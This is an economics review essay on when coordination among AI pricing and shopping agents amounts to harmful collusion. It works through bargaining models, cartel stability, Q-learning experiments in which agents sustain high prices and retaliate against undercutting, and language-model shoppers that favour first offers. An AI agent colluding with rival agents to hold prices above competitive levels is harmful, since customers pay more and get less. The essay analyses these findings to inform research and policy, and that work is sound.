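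Horn and Wolinsky (1988) found the same pattern for trade unions in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*. In their model, two groups of workers first decide whether to organise together or separately, and then bargain with the firm. They form one union if the firm can replace one group with the other, and two unions if it needs both. Segal (2003) gives a general condition in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*. Joining benefits the parties who join when the presence of others makes them less complementary to each other, and hurts them when it makes them more complementary. Here the other party is the buyer. The sellers can do nothing without the buyer, whether or not they join, so joining benefits them if they are substitutes for the buyer and hurts them if they are complements.

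Owners of necessary parts would earn more from the general public by posting one joint price, but each would rather keep its own veto when negotiating with a single large customer. An owner that expects to negotiate may therefore refuse to set a joint price, even though it would lower prices for everyone else.

Buyers do not always gain by uniting. Suppose two buyers each want one unit, which each values at 1, and a single supplier can provide both for 0.6. If the buyers unite, they get half of the 1.4 surplus, or 0.7. If they bargain separately, their combined share depends on how the cost is divided between the units. They still get 0.7 if each unit costs 0.3. They get only 0.6 if the first unit is free and the second costs 0.6, because each buyer is often bargaining over the expensive extra unit. If the first unit costs 0.6 and the second is free, they get 0.8 and would lose by uniting.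 *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries* (Inderst and Wey, 2003) derives the Shapley value from negotiations between pairs of firms and likewise finds that buyers' incentive to merge depends on whether suppliers' unit costs rise or fall.

### Going where the others are

Traders in shares or bonds also benefit from gathering in one place, because a sale moves the price less when more traders are present. Suppose that selling a block of shares moves the price by 10 dollars divided by the number of traders present. On an exchange with 1,000 traders, the seller loses 1 cent a share. If half of the traders leave for a second exchange, sellers on both lose 2 cents a share. A trader who leaves makes the first exchange less useful to everyone who stays, but doesn't compensate them.

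*Trading Volume and Asset Liquidity* (Pagano, 1989) analyses how traders choose between markets. Each trader judges a market by how many others they expect to find there. If trading costs the same everywhere, everyone ends up in one market. If costs differ, several outcomes can be stable: all trade may gather in one place, or large traders may use a separate market or look for a partner privately. Splitting trade between two markets makes traders worse off overall, but Pagano could not rank the outcomes when some traders search outside the exchange, so that kind of fragmentation may do more good than harm.

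Legal scholars Agranat and Gal (2025) expect a similar pull towards large AI agents. They argue in *Fueling Concentration* that people who let an agent shop for them also hand over their bargaining power. An agent that buys for many people can threaten to take all of their business elsewhere, so it gets better terms than a small agent. Those terms attract more users, some of them from other agents, which improves its terms again. Eventually a few agents dominate because of their size, even if their technology is no better than anyone else's.

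An agent can have bargaining power without representing a large share of any one product's buyers. Agranat and Gal imagine one that represents 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers, and can bargain over all three products at once with a retailer such as Target. Similarly, an agent that sells for many firms could withhold all their goods from a buyer that refuses its terms. Hadfield and Koh suggest that concentration could also arise if agents of one type work better with each other. They warn that a vendor might then sell agents that are good at keeping prices high together, which they call "backdoor collusion".

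Agranat and Gal reason from theory and offer no measurements. The Shapley arithmetic also gives some reason for caution, because a larger group of buyers gets no better terms per person than a smaller one when facing a single supplier with constant unit costs. Much of the benefit may instead come from being able to bargain at all. A person buying one flashlight pays the shelf price, whereas an agent buying for 100,000 people can ask several retailers to compete for the order. If most of that benefit comes with the first 100,000 users, a market could support many agents. Whether it tips towards a few is an empirical question that depends on how much the next million users add.

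### Cheaper agreements

Owners of necessary parts could solve their problem by agreeing on a joint price. In the two-part example, each owner's profit would rise from 0.111 to 0.125. If it costs either of them more than 0.014 to find the other, negotiate and check that both keep their word, the agreement isn't worth making. Buchanan and Yoon assume that such costs rule out these agreements.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents could dramatically cut the cost of using markets. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that this cost helps determine what firms do themselves and what they buy. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance all take human time. Agents can do this work at little extra cost, run many negotiations at once and keep going for months.

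One of Shahidi and colleagues' examples involves no prices. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for matching two groups, such as job applicants and employers. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. The process stops when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. No applicant and employer would then both prefer each other to the match they got. The procedure requires everyone to rank their options, which is impractical when there are thousands of them. Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could infer the rankings from people's stated preferences and past choices.

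They also describe several ways in which making transactions easier could backfire. If an agent can write a tailored application in seconds, each job seeker has a reason to send hundreds, and employers struggle to find the right candidate. Each agent serves its own user well but adds to the congestion for everyone else. Charging for access may reduce such congestion. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced a system that lets site owners charge AI agents for each page they collect. But these fees could create an anticommons. If an agent needs pages from five sites to answer one question and each site sets its fee separately, the total may be so high that both the sites and the user would be better off with lower fees. Sites that offer the same information would avoid this problem because they would compete on price.

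Better matching can also raise prices, because an agent that finds exactly what its user likes makes other products poorer substitutes. In the four-seller logit market, doubling μ, which measures how different the products seem, raises the competitive price from 1.33 to 1.64 without any coordination. Price differences between sellers have largely persisted despite the internet, which many economists expected to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues add that firms may respond to capable agents by making their prices harder to compare, and that an agent provided by a shopping platform may steer its users towards whatever benefits the platform. They leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

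Lower transaction costs make it easier to negotiate and monitor agreements that help buyers, but also agreements between rivals to keep prices up. It therefore matters which kind of agreement the agents are making.

### Telling helpful coordination from collusion

The type of goods is the first clue to whether coordination is harmful. Sellers of substitutes gain from coordination mainly by ending the competition between them, while sellers of complements gain by removing an excessive markup. But competitors can also coordinate to everyone's benefit, as when two railways align their timetables. We therefore also need to know who is made worse off, including people outside the arrangement, and whether output rises or falls. A group that profits by making something scarce has to reduce the quantity traded, while a group that removes an obstacle usually increases it.

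As a working test, coordination is collusion if it joins substitutes, makes the other side of the market worse off and fails to increase output. This includes cases where output stays the same. If bidders rig an auction for a single painting, for example, the painting still sells, but the seller gets less. Coordination is helpful if output rises and nobody outside the group loses. If output rises but someone outside the group loses, the arrangement both creates and redistributes value, and people may reasonably disagree about the redistribution.

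An agent that bargains for a group of buyers can fall on either side of this line. Suppose first that it faces a monopolist with no costs, who charges 1/2 and sells 1/2. The agent negotiates the price down to 1/4, and its users buy 3/4. The seller loses 0.06 and the buyers gain 0.16. The buyers were not competing for a limited supply, and more of them now get what they want.

Suppose instead that many small growers compete to supply the same buyers, and that each additional unit costs more to grow, so that buying a quantity Q requires a price of Q. If the buyers act separately, they buy 1/2 at a price of 1/2. An agent buying for all of them can do better by buying only 1/3, which lowers the price to 1/3. The buyers gain 0.04, but the growers lose 0.07. Because the price falls in both examples, we have to look at the quantity to tell whether the agent is helping.

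| Arrangement | Substitutes or complements | Who loses | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four logit sellers charge 2.05 instead of 1.33 | Substitutes | Customers | Falls: 76% of customers buy, down from 98% |
| Two owners of necessary parts set a joint price | Complements | Nobody | Rises from 0.33 to 0.50 |
| An agent bargains with a monopolist for many buyers | Neither | The monopolist | Rises from 0.50 to 0.75 |
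| An agent holds back purchases from small growers | Substitutes (buyers compete for the same supply) | The growers | Falls from 0.50 to 0.33 |

Applying the test to a real shopping agent would require wider measurements. Suppliers that give a strong buyer a discount may charge weaker buyers more, which economists call the waterbed effect. Haucap, Heimeshoff and colleagues say it is unclear whether consumers lose from this overall, so an investigator would need to include purchases by people who don't use the agent. Agranat and Gal warn that a dominant agent might keep the savings, in which case the relevant price includes its fees. Output may also change slowly if low prices discourage suppliers from investing. In *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency*, Inderst and Wey (2010) challenge the common view that buyer power discourages investment, so an investigator shouldn't assume that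 it does.

Sellers in a cartel and their customers can agree on what the cartel does, even if they disagree about what to call it. In the four-seller market, both sides would find that the monopoly price costs customers more than the sellers gain. Some people who work on AI safety hold that collusion is only cooperation that one dislikes, and it is true that a cartel's sellers would say they have solved a coordination problem, while anyone who loses from a joint effort can call it collusion. But that is a disagreement about labels, and the effects can still be compared. Defining collusion by secrecy rather than by its effects would miss the Perth petrol chains, whose prices were public, and would include two firms that quietly develop a useful product together.

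The claim is partly right, though. Measuring lost output and harm to customers doesn't require a value judgement, but deciding that they are what matter does. Good and bad coordination also use the same skills. An agent that can predict another agent's response and stick to a joint plan could help lower the price of two parts that are both needed, or raise the price of two that compete.

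## The case that markets undo coordination

A seller that gains from a high price gains even more if its rivals charge that price while it charges less. It can give a few customers a secret discount, stay out of the arrangement, or enter the market once the others have raised their prices. Sceptics about collusion expect these temptations to undermine it in most markets, whether people or programs set the prices.

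### Secret discounts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that sellers who all want the monopoly price often fail to keep it because they cannot easily tell who is undercutting. A seller that suspects a rival of giving discounts has only indirect evidence. Its own regular customers may be leaving for that rival, or the rival may be keeping too many of its old customers or winning too many new ones. These things also happen by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 can attribute 20 losses to bad luck, but not 400 losses in 1,000 rounds.

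Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each discount. If a seller gives discounts to n customers, the chance that the rival hears of at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 customers and 99.996% for 1,000. Sellers therefore do better to cheat with a few large customers, and a cartel is safest when it sells to many small ones.

Stigler also calculated how much business a cheat could take without being noticed. With ten sellers, 100 regular customers between them and a 90% chance that a customer stays put, a cheat could take about 5% of a normal seller's sales from each rival before that rival became suspicious, or about 50% in all. If the nine rivals pooled their records, the cheat could take only 28.5%.

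He admitted that his evidence was modest. In 1939, American steel mills sold cold-rolled strip, which had the least concentrated production, at an average of 8.8% below list price. For structural shapes, which had the most concentrated, the average discount was 3.2%. Across 17 industries, profits were related to concentration only where the four largest firms made more than about 80% of the output.

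The best reply to Stigler comes from his own article. He called sealed bids that officials open in public the ideal instrument for detecting price cuts, and predicted that collusion would work best against governments, which buy this way. Prices in online shops are just as public, so his theory predicts more collusion among pricing programs there. It still predicts undercutting where prices are private, and AI could make more of them private. Sellers would have an obvious reason to offer secret discounts to a large buying agent of the kind Agranat and Gal expect, because one offer seen only by that agent could win the orders of 100,000 people.

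Cheating doesn't necessarily destroy a cartel. Bernheim and Madsen (2014), in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels*, point out that members of real cartels do cheat, apparently on purpose, and often go unpunished even when the others find out. In their theory, some price cutting is part of the cartel's equilibrium. Secret discounts are therefore not enough for an investigator to conclude that the sellers are competing.

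### Agreeing without talking

In 2018, Kühn and Tadelis argued that algorithms would struggle to settle on a price without communicating. Schwalbe's *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* reviewed the research that same year and concluded that collusion by algorithms was much harder to achieve than legal scholars had assumed and was not then a relevant concern. Both drew on laboratory experiments with people, in which talking makes a large difference. Fonseca and Normann's *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012) found that communication raised profits whatever the number of sellers, and most of all in medium-sized markets. The sellers also kept colluding after the experimenters cut off communication, so one conversation may be enough to sustain collusion.

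Schwalbe added that learning programs take a long time to reach high prices and even then fall short of the monopoly profit. The objection about profit is weak, because a common price of 1.70 already gives the four logit sellers 68% of the available gain. The objection about speed is stronger against programs that learn in the market than against programs that a vendor trains beforehand, and it does not apply to language models. Only experiments can show whether language models can settle on a price without talking.

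### Outsiders earn the most

Suppose that three firms compete on quantity, the price is 1 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Each firm produces 1/4, the price is 1/4 and each earns 0.063. If two of them merge, the two remaining firms produce 1/3 each and the price rises to 1/3. The merged firm earns 0.111, less than the 0.125 that its two halves earned before. The third firm, which took no part in the merger, also earns 0.111, up from 0.063.

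The merged firm loses because, when it cuts back, the outsider earns most by producing more, which reverses part of the price increase. If the outsider kept making 1/4, the merged firm would make 3/8 and earn 0.141. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses from Horizontal Merger*, showed that with straight-line demand and constant unit costs, such a merger is profitable only if it includes at least 80% of the firms. The same arithmetic applies to a group of sellers that agree to act as one.

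A merger that saves costs can still be profitable, and the paradox disappears when firms compete on price. Deneckere and Davidson (1985) showed in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition* that mergers between price-setting firms are profitable because outsiders respond to the merged firm's price increase by raising their own prices. They also found that the outsiders gain more than the firms that merge, so each firm would rather let others merge.

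In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) asked how large a cartel can be if its members are free to leave. In their model, the cartel sets the price, and the firms outside it, called the fringe, take that price as given and sell as much as they profitably can. An outsider earns more than a member because it gets the same price without holding back output. A cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving and no outsider would earn more by joining, once the cartel has adjusted its price to the move.

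Suppose each of four growers has rising costs (the cost of its last unit equals the quantity it grows), and buyers take 4 × (1 − price). If nobody joins a cartel, the price is 0.50 and each grower earns 0.125. A cartel of all four would charge 0.67, and each would earn 0.167. But a grower that left would earn 0.169, because the other three would still charge 0.58. The stable cartel has three members. If there are ten growers and buyers take 10 × (1 − price), the stable cartel still has three members, and they can raise the price only from 0.50 to 0.51.

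The four logit sellers have more reason to stay together. Suppose some of them set their prices jointly, while each of the others chooses the price that maximises its own profit.

| Sellers in the group | Grower in the group | Grower outside | Logit seller in the group | Logit seller outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.125 | – | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.169 | 0.112 | 0.159 |
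| 4 | 0.167 | – | 0.201 | – |

In the logit market too, the outsider earns more than the members, but it would earn even more by joining. If one seller leaves a group of four, the other three maximise their profit by cutting their price from 2.05 to 1.59, and the seller that left earns 0.159 instead of 0.201. Whether outsiders undo coordination in a market therefore depends on how far the price falls when one seller leaves. Both calculations assume that the members of the group don't undercut one another. Lee similarly finds that, among language models, the model that pulled prices up earned less than the colluding models that priced just below it.

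### Copying a rival or learning from one's own profit

When firms find their prices by trial and error, the result depends on whose success they look at.

Suppose first that each of the four logit sellers copies whichever seller earned the most in the last round, and that occasionally one of them tries a new price. All start at a price of 2.05. One cuts its price to 1.50 and earns 0.34 while the others earn 0.08. The others copy it, and each seller then earns 0.12. Another cuts its price to 1.40 and earns 0.129 while the others earn 0.108. They copy that price too, and each seller then earns 0.098.

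The copying doesn't even stop at the competitive price of 1.33. A seller that goes from there to 1.25 reduces its own profit from 0.082 to 0.078, but its rivals' profits fall further, to 0.074. It is now the most profitable seller in the market, so the others copy it. Prices come to rest where

p − c = μ

which is 1.25. Each seller then earns 0.062, less than under ordinary competition. If the goods were identical, μ would be 0 and the price would fall all the way to cost. Vega-Redondo (1997) proved the corresponding result for quantity competition in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*: sellers who imitate the most profitable firm and rarely experiment end up with a price equal to cost.

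Now suppose each seller looks only at its own profit and changes its price by a fixed step every round. If its profit rose, it takes another step in the same direction, and if its profit fell, it reverses direction. *Through Trial and Error to Collusion* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) shows that a rule of this kind, applied to quantities instead of prices, leads to collusion without threats or punishment.

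The four-seller market shows how this can happen. All four sellers start at a price of 1.33 and change it by 0.05 each round, three upwards and one downwards. After two rounds the three have lost customers to the fourth, so they start cutting their prices too. In the third round all four cut prices and earn less than in the round before, so they all switch to raising prices. Each increase then raises profit because the other sellers are also increasing their prices. Around the eighteenth round, three sellers charge 2.13 and the fourth charges 1.93. Further increases lower everyone's profit, so the sellers move back and forth around these prices, with a collusion index of about 0.97.

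This depends on the sellers changing their prices at the same time. If only one changes its price while the others hold theirs, it learns that undercutting is profitable, and a market in which sellers take turns experimenting ends up at 1.33.

Experiments suggest that people imitate when they can. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999), Huck, Normann and Oechssler found that markets were more competitive when subjects had information about other firms' quantities and profits, and less competitive when they had information about demand and costs. The language-model agents studied by Fish and colleagues and by Lee saw their rivals' prices but only their own profits, so they could not have copied the most profitable seller directly.

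### More sellers

In the logit market, the patience threshold rises from 0.39 with two sellers to 0.62 with five, which looks like a small change for firms that reprice daily. In laboratory experiments, the number of sellers affects collusion much more strongly. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler compared quantity competition among two, three, four and five sellers who could not talk to each other. Pairs sometimes colluded, groups of three tended to produce the Cournot quantities, and groups of four or five never colluded. Some of the larger groups produced so much that the price came close to cost.

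This is probably the most direct evidence that adding sellers undoes tacit collusion, though the subjects were people, who had limited time to learn and could not commit to a rule. Calvano and colleagues report that their Q-learning programs still colluded substantially with three or four sellers, though less than with two.

High prices also attract new sellers. Suppose a fifth seller with an equally good product enters the logit market while the other four charge 2.05. Its best price is 1.57, at which it earns 0.32, and the profit of each of the others falls from 0.20 to 0.09. If the four let the newcomer into the arrangement, each of the five earns 0.17. If they go back to competing, each earns 0.06. If they admit every newcomer, more sellers will enter until the profit no longer covers the cost of entering.

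A firm decides whether to enter a market based on what it expects to happen afterwards. An entrant that could count on 0.32 for a year might build a factory, but one that expects rivals to cut prices the next morning can count on only 0.06. Programs that reprice within the day therefore weaken the threat of entry, just as they weaken the incentive to undercut. A firm with low start-up costs might enter anyway.

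Real cartels have lasted long enough to cause harm. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) found an average life of about five years across many studies, though many cartels collapsed within a year and others lasted more than a decade. Cheating ended some, but new entrants and the difficulty of adapting the agreement to changing conditions were bigger problems. These figures cover only cartels that somebody discovered or recorded. Stigler had warned that the history of cartels is biased towards the failures, because a cartel that avoids price wars is less likely to come to light.

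Their later work poses a harder problem for the theory of punishment. Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a study of convicted international cartels, found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, while cartels with a scheme for compensating members were less likely to. Retaliation may partly be a symptom of a cartel already in trouble. Compensation requires records, payments and usually meetings. Programs that interact only through their prices can retaliate, but they have no obvious way to compensate each other. If successful human cartels depend on compensation, we can learn less from them about how well such programs could sustain collusion.

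### Human sellers among AI sellers

In most markets, some sellers will keep setting prices by hand. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study how one such seller affects the others' prices. Their model has N sellers of identical goods that cost nothing to make. Prices range from 0 to 1, the cheapest seller serves the whole market, and the competitive price is essentially 0. The AI sellers' strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly one with a price of 1. Then one seller switches to pricing by hand.

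Collina and colleagues assume that this person follows a no-regret strategy, which means that over a long period their average profit is at least as high as any fixed price would have earned against the prices the others actually charged. A person who usually charges whatever has worked before and experiments a little roughly fits that description.

The outcome depends on how the AI sellers respond to the first price cut. If they charge 0 permanently, the price collapses. But they can deter each other from undercutting with a milder threat, which is to charge 1/N after any undercut. Each AI seller already earns 1/N at the high price, and an undercutter could not earn more than that in the long run once the others charge 1/N. The human seller undercuts anyway and triggers the drop to 1/N, then learns to charge just under 1/N and wins every sale. The market price stays near 1/N, which is well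 above 0 if there are few sellers.

By randomising their prices, the AI sellers can keep the price somewhat higher. A short argument shows how much higher, for a human seller who earned no more than an equal share, 1/N, before switching. Switching can't have raised that seller's profit, because otherwise the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. So no fixed price x can earn more than 1/N against the others, and the chance that all of them charge more than x is at most 1/(Nx). Adding up these chances over all prices from 0 to 1 gives a limit on the average market price:

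(ln N + 1) ÷ N

Collina and colleagues construct strategies that reach this limit. They also prove a limit of the same order for any seller in the less profitable half of the market. If M sellers switch, the price is at most M ÷ eᴹ⁻¹, no matter what the other sellers do.

| Sellers in the market | Highest price with one human seller | | Human sellers | Highest price, any number of AI sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
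| 2 | 0.85 | | 2 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.60 | | 3 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.33 | | 4 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.06 | | 5 | 0.09 |

One human seller is therefore a strong safeguard in a market of a hundred sellers but a weak one in a market of four, where the price could still be 60% of its maximum. In some cases, the price can stay close to its maximum: if the seller that switches was the most profitable one, or if the AI sellers know who has switched and adapt their strategies. Agents that recognise a human competitor from its pricing seem quite feasible, so the second exception could matter more than the main result.

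The model leaves out differences between products, unequal costs and random demand, and assumes the AI sellers have already reached an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues cite laboratory studies that partly support the model. Normann and Sternberg, and separately Werner, found higher prices when algorithms replaced more of the human sellers. Schauer and Schnurr found that mixed markets could have lower prices than markets with only human sellers, because people and algorithms had trouble coordinating.

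### Buyers who take the first offer

A price cut wins customers only if buyers compare prices and take the better offer. Stigler's cheats, the outsiders, new entrants and human sellers all depend on buyers doing this, but AI buyers may not always do it.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which language-model assistants shopped for customers and other agents sold for restaurants or building contractors. Each assistant had to find the business that met all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price. It could search, exchange messages with sellers, receive proposals and pay. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

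Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Assistants accepted it 60–100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time under some conditions. GPT-4.1, shopping for contractors, was the least biased, but it still accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage across the models. Search result order made little difference to the leading models, so sellers gained more from replying quickly than from ranking high.

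More choice did not help either. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more businesses as the list grew, but its customers were no better off.

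Buyers like these would make undercutting less profitable. Suppose that some customers in the four-seller market take the first offer they get at any price up to 2.05, and that each seller is equally likely to reply first. The rest compare prices as before. A seller that undercuts now wins some of the customers who compare, but also gives a discount to those who would have paid 2.05 anyway. Once about two thirds of customers take the first offer, no price cut raises a seller's profit, even in a single round with no retaliation, so the sellers wouldn't need patience or threats to keep the price up. Diamond (1971) reached a similar conclusion about human shoppers in *A Model of Price Adjustment*, where even a small cost of getting another quotation lets many separate sellers charge the monopoly price.

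The experiments don't establish that AI buyers will cause this. They used models from 2024 and 2025 in a market where neither side learned from earlier purchases. The share of first offers accepted also doesn't measure how much customers overpaid, since taking the first of several equally good offers costs them nothing extra. When Bansal and colleagues gave the assistants the three best-matching businesses directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for their customers. The bias toward first offers may also be easy to fix, for instance by having the marketplace hold back all proposals until a deadline. An assistant that then compared every offer would respond to small price differences more reliably than most people do, so undercutting would be more profitable than it is with human shoppers.

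## Do learning programs punish undercutting, or fail to learn it?

Two Q-learning agents that both charge 1.78 in the two-seller logit market earn 0.322 each per round. Either could earn 0.354 in the next round by charging 1.62 instead. Calvano and colleagues found that agents in this position usually keep their prices up, and researchers still disagree about why. The agents may have learned that a rival retaliates against price cuts, or they may never have found out what a lower price would earn. Better software should bring prices down if the agents failed to learn, but it might retaliate more reliably if they learned to retaliate.

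### One step of learning

When a Q-learning agent updates its estimate for a price, it counts both the profit it has just earned and the best estimate in the situation that follows. Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78, with a learning rate α of 0.15 and a discount factor δ of 0.95. Charging 1.78 forever is worth 0.322 ÷ 0.05, or 6.45, and the agent's estimate for that price has reached this value. Its estimate for 1.62 is 6.40. It now tries 1.62 at random and earns 0.354. In the next situation, its own last price is 1.62 and its rival's is 1.78. If the highest estimate in that row is 6.20, the new estimate for the undercut is

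0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.38

The estimate falls even though the agent earned more than usual. If the agent keeps trying 1.62 and the highest estimate in the next row stays at 6.20, the estimate for 1.62 continues to fall towards 6.24. If the highest estimate in the next row were 6.45 instead, the estimate for 1.62 would rise towards 6.48, and the agent would start undercutting once that estimate passed 6.45.

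The dividing line is about 6.41, so a value only half a percent below 6.45 is enough to stop the agent from undercutting. The value may be low because the rival does cut its price in that situation, or because the agent has rarely been in that situation and its estimates are wrong. The agent charges 1.78 in both cases, so its price alone cannot settle the disagreement.

### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues gave their agents 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. An agent picks a random price in round t with probability e^(−βt). In their main experiment β was 0.000004, so agents still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, but only 2% after a million. An agent visited each cell about 20 times through random choices alone.

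They tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither agent had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds. This took about 400,000 to several million rounds. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination, and 0.85 in the main experiment. In 28% of those sessions both agents settled on the same constant price, and in 37% they settled on different constant prices. In the rest, prices moved in cycles, mostly of two rounds.

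Calvano and colleagues tested why the agents did not undercut by taking control of one of them for a single round and making it charge the price that would earn it the most in that round. When the agents had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the undercutter's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

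After a small forced price cut, both agents charged even less than the forced price in the next round. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a stable level.

The agents also competed when theory says they should. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the two-seller patience threshold of 0.39, the collusion index was only 0.16. Agents without memory, which cannot respond to an undercut, also earned little more than the competitive profit. (The index can reach 0.12 just because the exact competitive price is not among the 15 available.)

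With three sellers the index was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56.

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2021) had Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices instead of setting them simultaneously. Each kept its price for two rounds and based its next price only on the rival's current one. Prices again ended up above the competitive level. They often settled at a constant high level when sellers had few prices to choose from, and increasingly moved in cycles as the number of available prices grew. Calvano and colleagues doubt that sellers using software would commit to a price in this way, and the commitment may make coordination easier.

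### Lower prices that agents never tested properly

Suppose two agents have no memory and care only about the current round. One of them last tried a price of 1.62 when its rival was experimenting with 1.43, and earned 0.18. Later they both settle at 1.78 and earn 0.32 each. Undercutting to 1.62 would now earn the first agent 0.35, but its table still values that price at 0.18, so it keeps its price high without any threat of punishment.

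*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) compares programs that learn only from the prices they charge with programs that also work out, after every round, what every other price would have earned. The second kind would immediately correct the 0.18 to 0.35. It priced competitively, while the first kind could keep prices close to the monopoly level. A seller can make these calculations only if it knows how customers respond to prices, and many real sellers don't know this.

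Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the two groups' programs explore differently. Some programs start with very high estimates and try each price until its estimate falls, which can leave prices high by mistake. Calvano and colleagues maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion. Their original experiment partly supports this reply. If untested prices were the whole explanation, impatient agents and agents without memory should also have kept prices high, but they didn't.

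In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, a study of programs that operate batteries, Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute seemingly collusive outcomes to insufficient exploration. That explains why many of Calvano and colleagues' agents failed to find their best reply when they explored little, but not why profits in the same experiment tended to be highest when the agents explored a lot and learned slowly. If prices were high because the agents hadn't learned to undercut, more exploration should have lowered them.

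*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that agents cannot learn to collude while their rivals explore by choosing prices at random, because a random price does not punish anything. Agents can learn about retaliation only as exploration fades, which is also when they stop testing alternatives.

Another possible cause is that programs that learn together make related mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) summarises this account, which comes from Banchio and Mantegazza. Suppose one agent cuts its price and earns more for a few rounds. Its rival then earns less at the high price and also switches to a lower one. Now both earn little, so both lower their estimates of what low prices earn and return to high prices. The agents learn about high and low prices mostly from rounds in which both charge the same kind of price.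 Each therefore compares the 0.322 it earns when both prices are high with the roughly 0.223 it earns when both are low, and rarely observes the 0.354 it would earn by undercutting a high price.

Linked errors can explain high prices among agents without memory, and perhaps some of the high prices among agents with memory. But they don't explain why Calvano and colleagues' agents needed memory to earn much more than the competitive profit.

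Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel question whether the forced price cut shows that the agents deter undercutting. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues found strategies that produce the whole pattern (the rival cuts its price, prices recover and the undercut loses money) without being an equilibrium or a punishment scheme. Proving deterrence would require checking every possible way of deviating. Den Boer and colleagues did this for agents with two prices, but with 15 prices there are far too many strategies to list. If this objection is right, Calvano and colleagues' test still shows that one particular undercut was unprofitable, but not that every undercut would be.

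### High prices without threats

A seller's program can also keep prices high while performing well by a demanding standard. Research on learning in games often measures performance by regret, the profit a program missed. Ordinary regret is how much more the best fixed price would have earned than the seller actually did. The human seller in Collina and colleagues' model avoids this kind of regret.

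Swap regret is a stricter measure because it is calculated separately for each price a program charged. For the rounds in which the program charged 0.90, for example, it measures how much more the program would have earned by charging the best alternative price in just those rounds. A program has no swap regret if these missed profits, averaged over all rounds, shrink to zero.

Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and the highest possible price is 1. In each round they both charge the same random price. It is 1 in 37% of the rounds and between 0.37 and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.74, so each seller earns an average of 0.37 per round. The random prices can be distributed so that no fixed price would have earned a seller more, so neither has ordinary regret. But both have a lot of swap regret, because in the rounds where both charged 1, each earned 0.50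 and could have earned 0.99 by charging 0.99 instead.

Two sellers that both have no swap regret cannot keep prices high in this market. At the highest price that either charges in a noticeable share of rounds, a seller makes a sale only when its rival charges the same price, and then they share the customers. Charging a cent less would have won all of them. If the rival was always cheaper in those rounds, the seller earned nothing and would have done better with some lower price. Either way, it has swap regret, so it must give up that price. The same argument applies to the next highest price, and so on down to about one price step above cost.

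Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning programs in a market of this kind. They tried every pairing, with ten runs each lasting ten million rounds. Most pairings ended at nearly competitive prices, though programs that learned only from their own profits often needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. Q-learning was not one of the seven. (The same work found that language-model agents could keep prices high in some configurations.)

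The clearest exception was UCB, which chooses the price with the best record after adding a bonus for prices it has seldom tried. Two UCB programs kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the ceiling, probably because UCB chooses without randomness, so two copies can choose the same prices at the same time and rarely get data on what undercutting earns.

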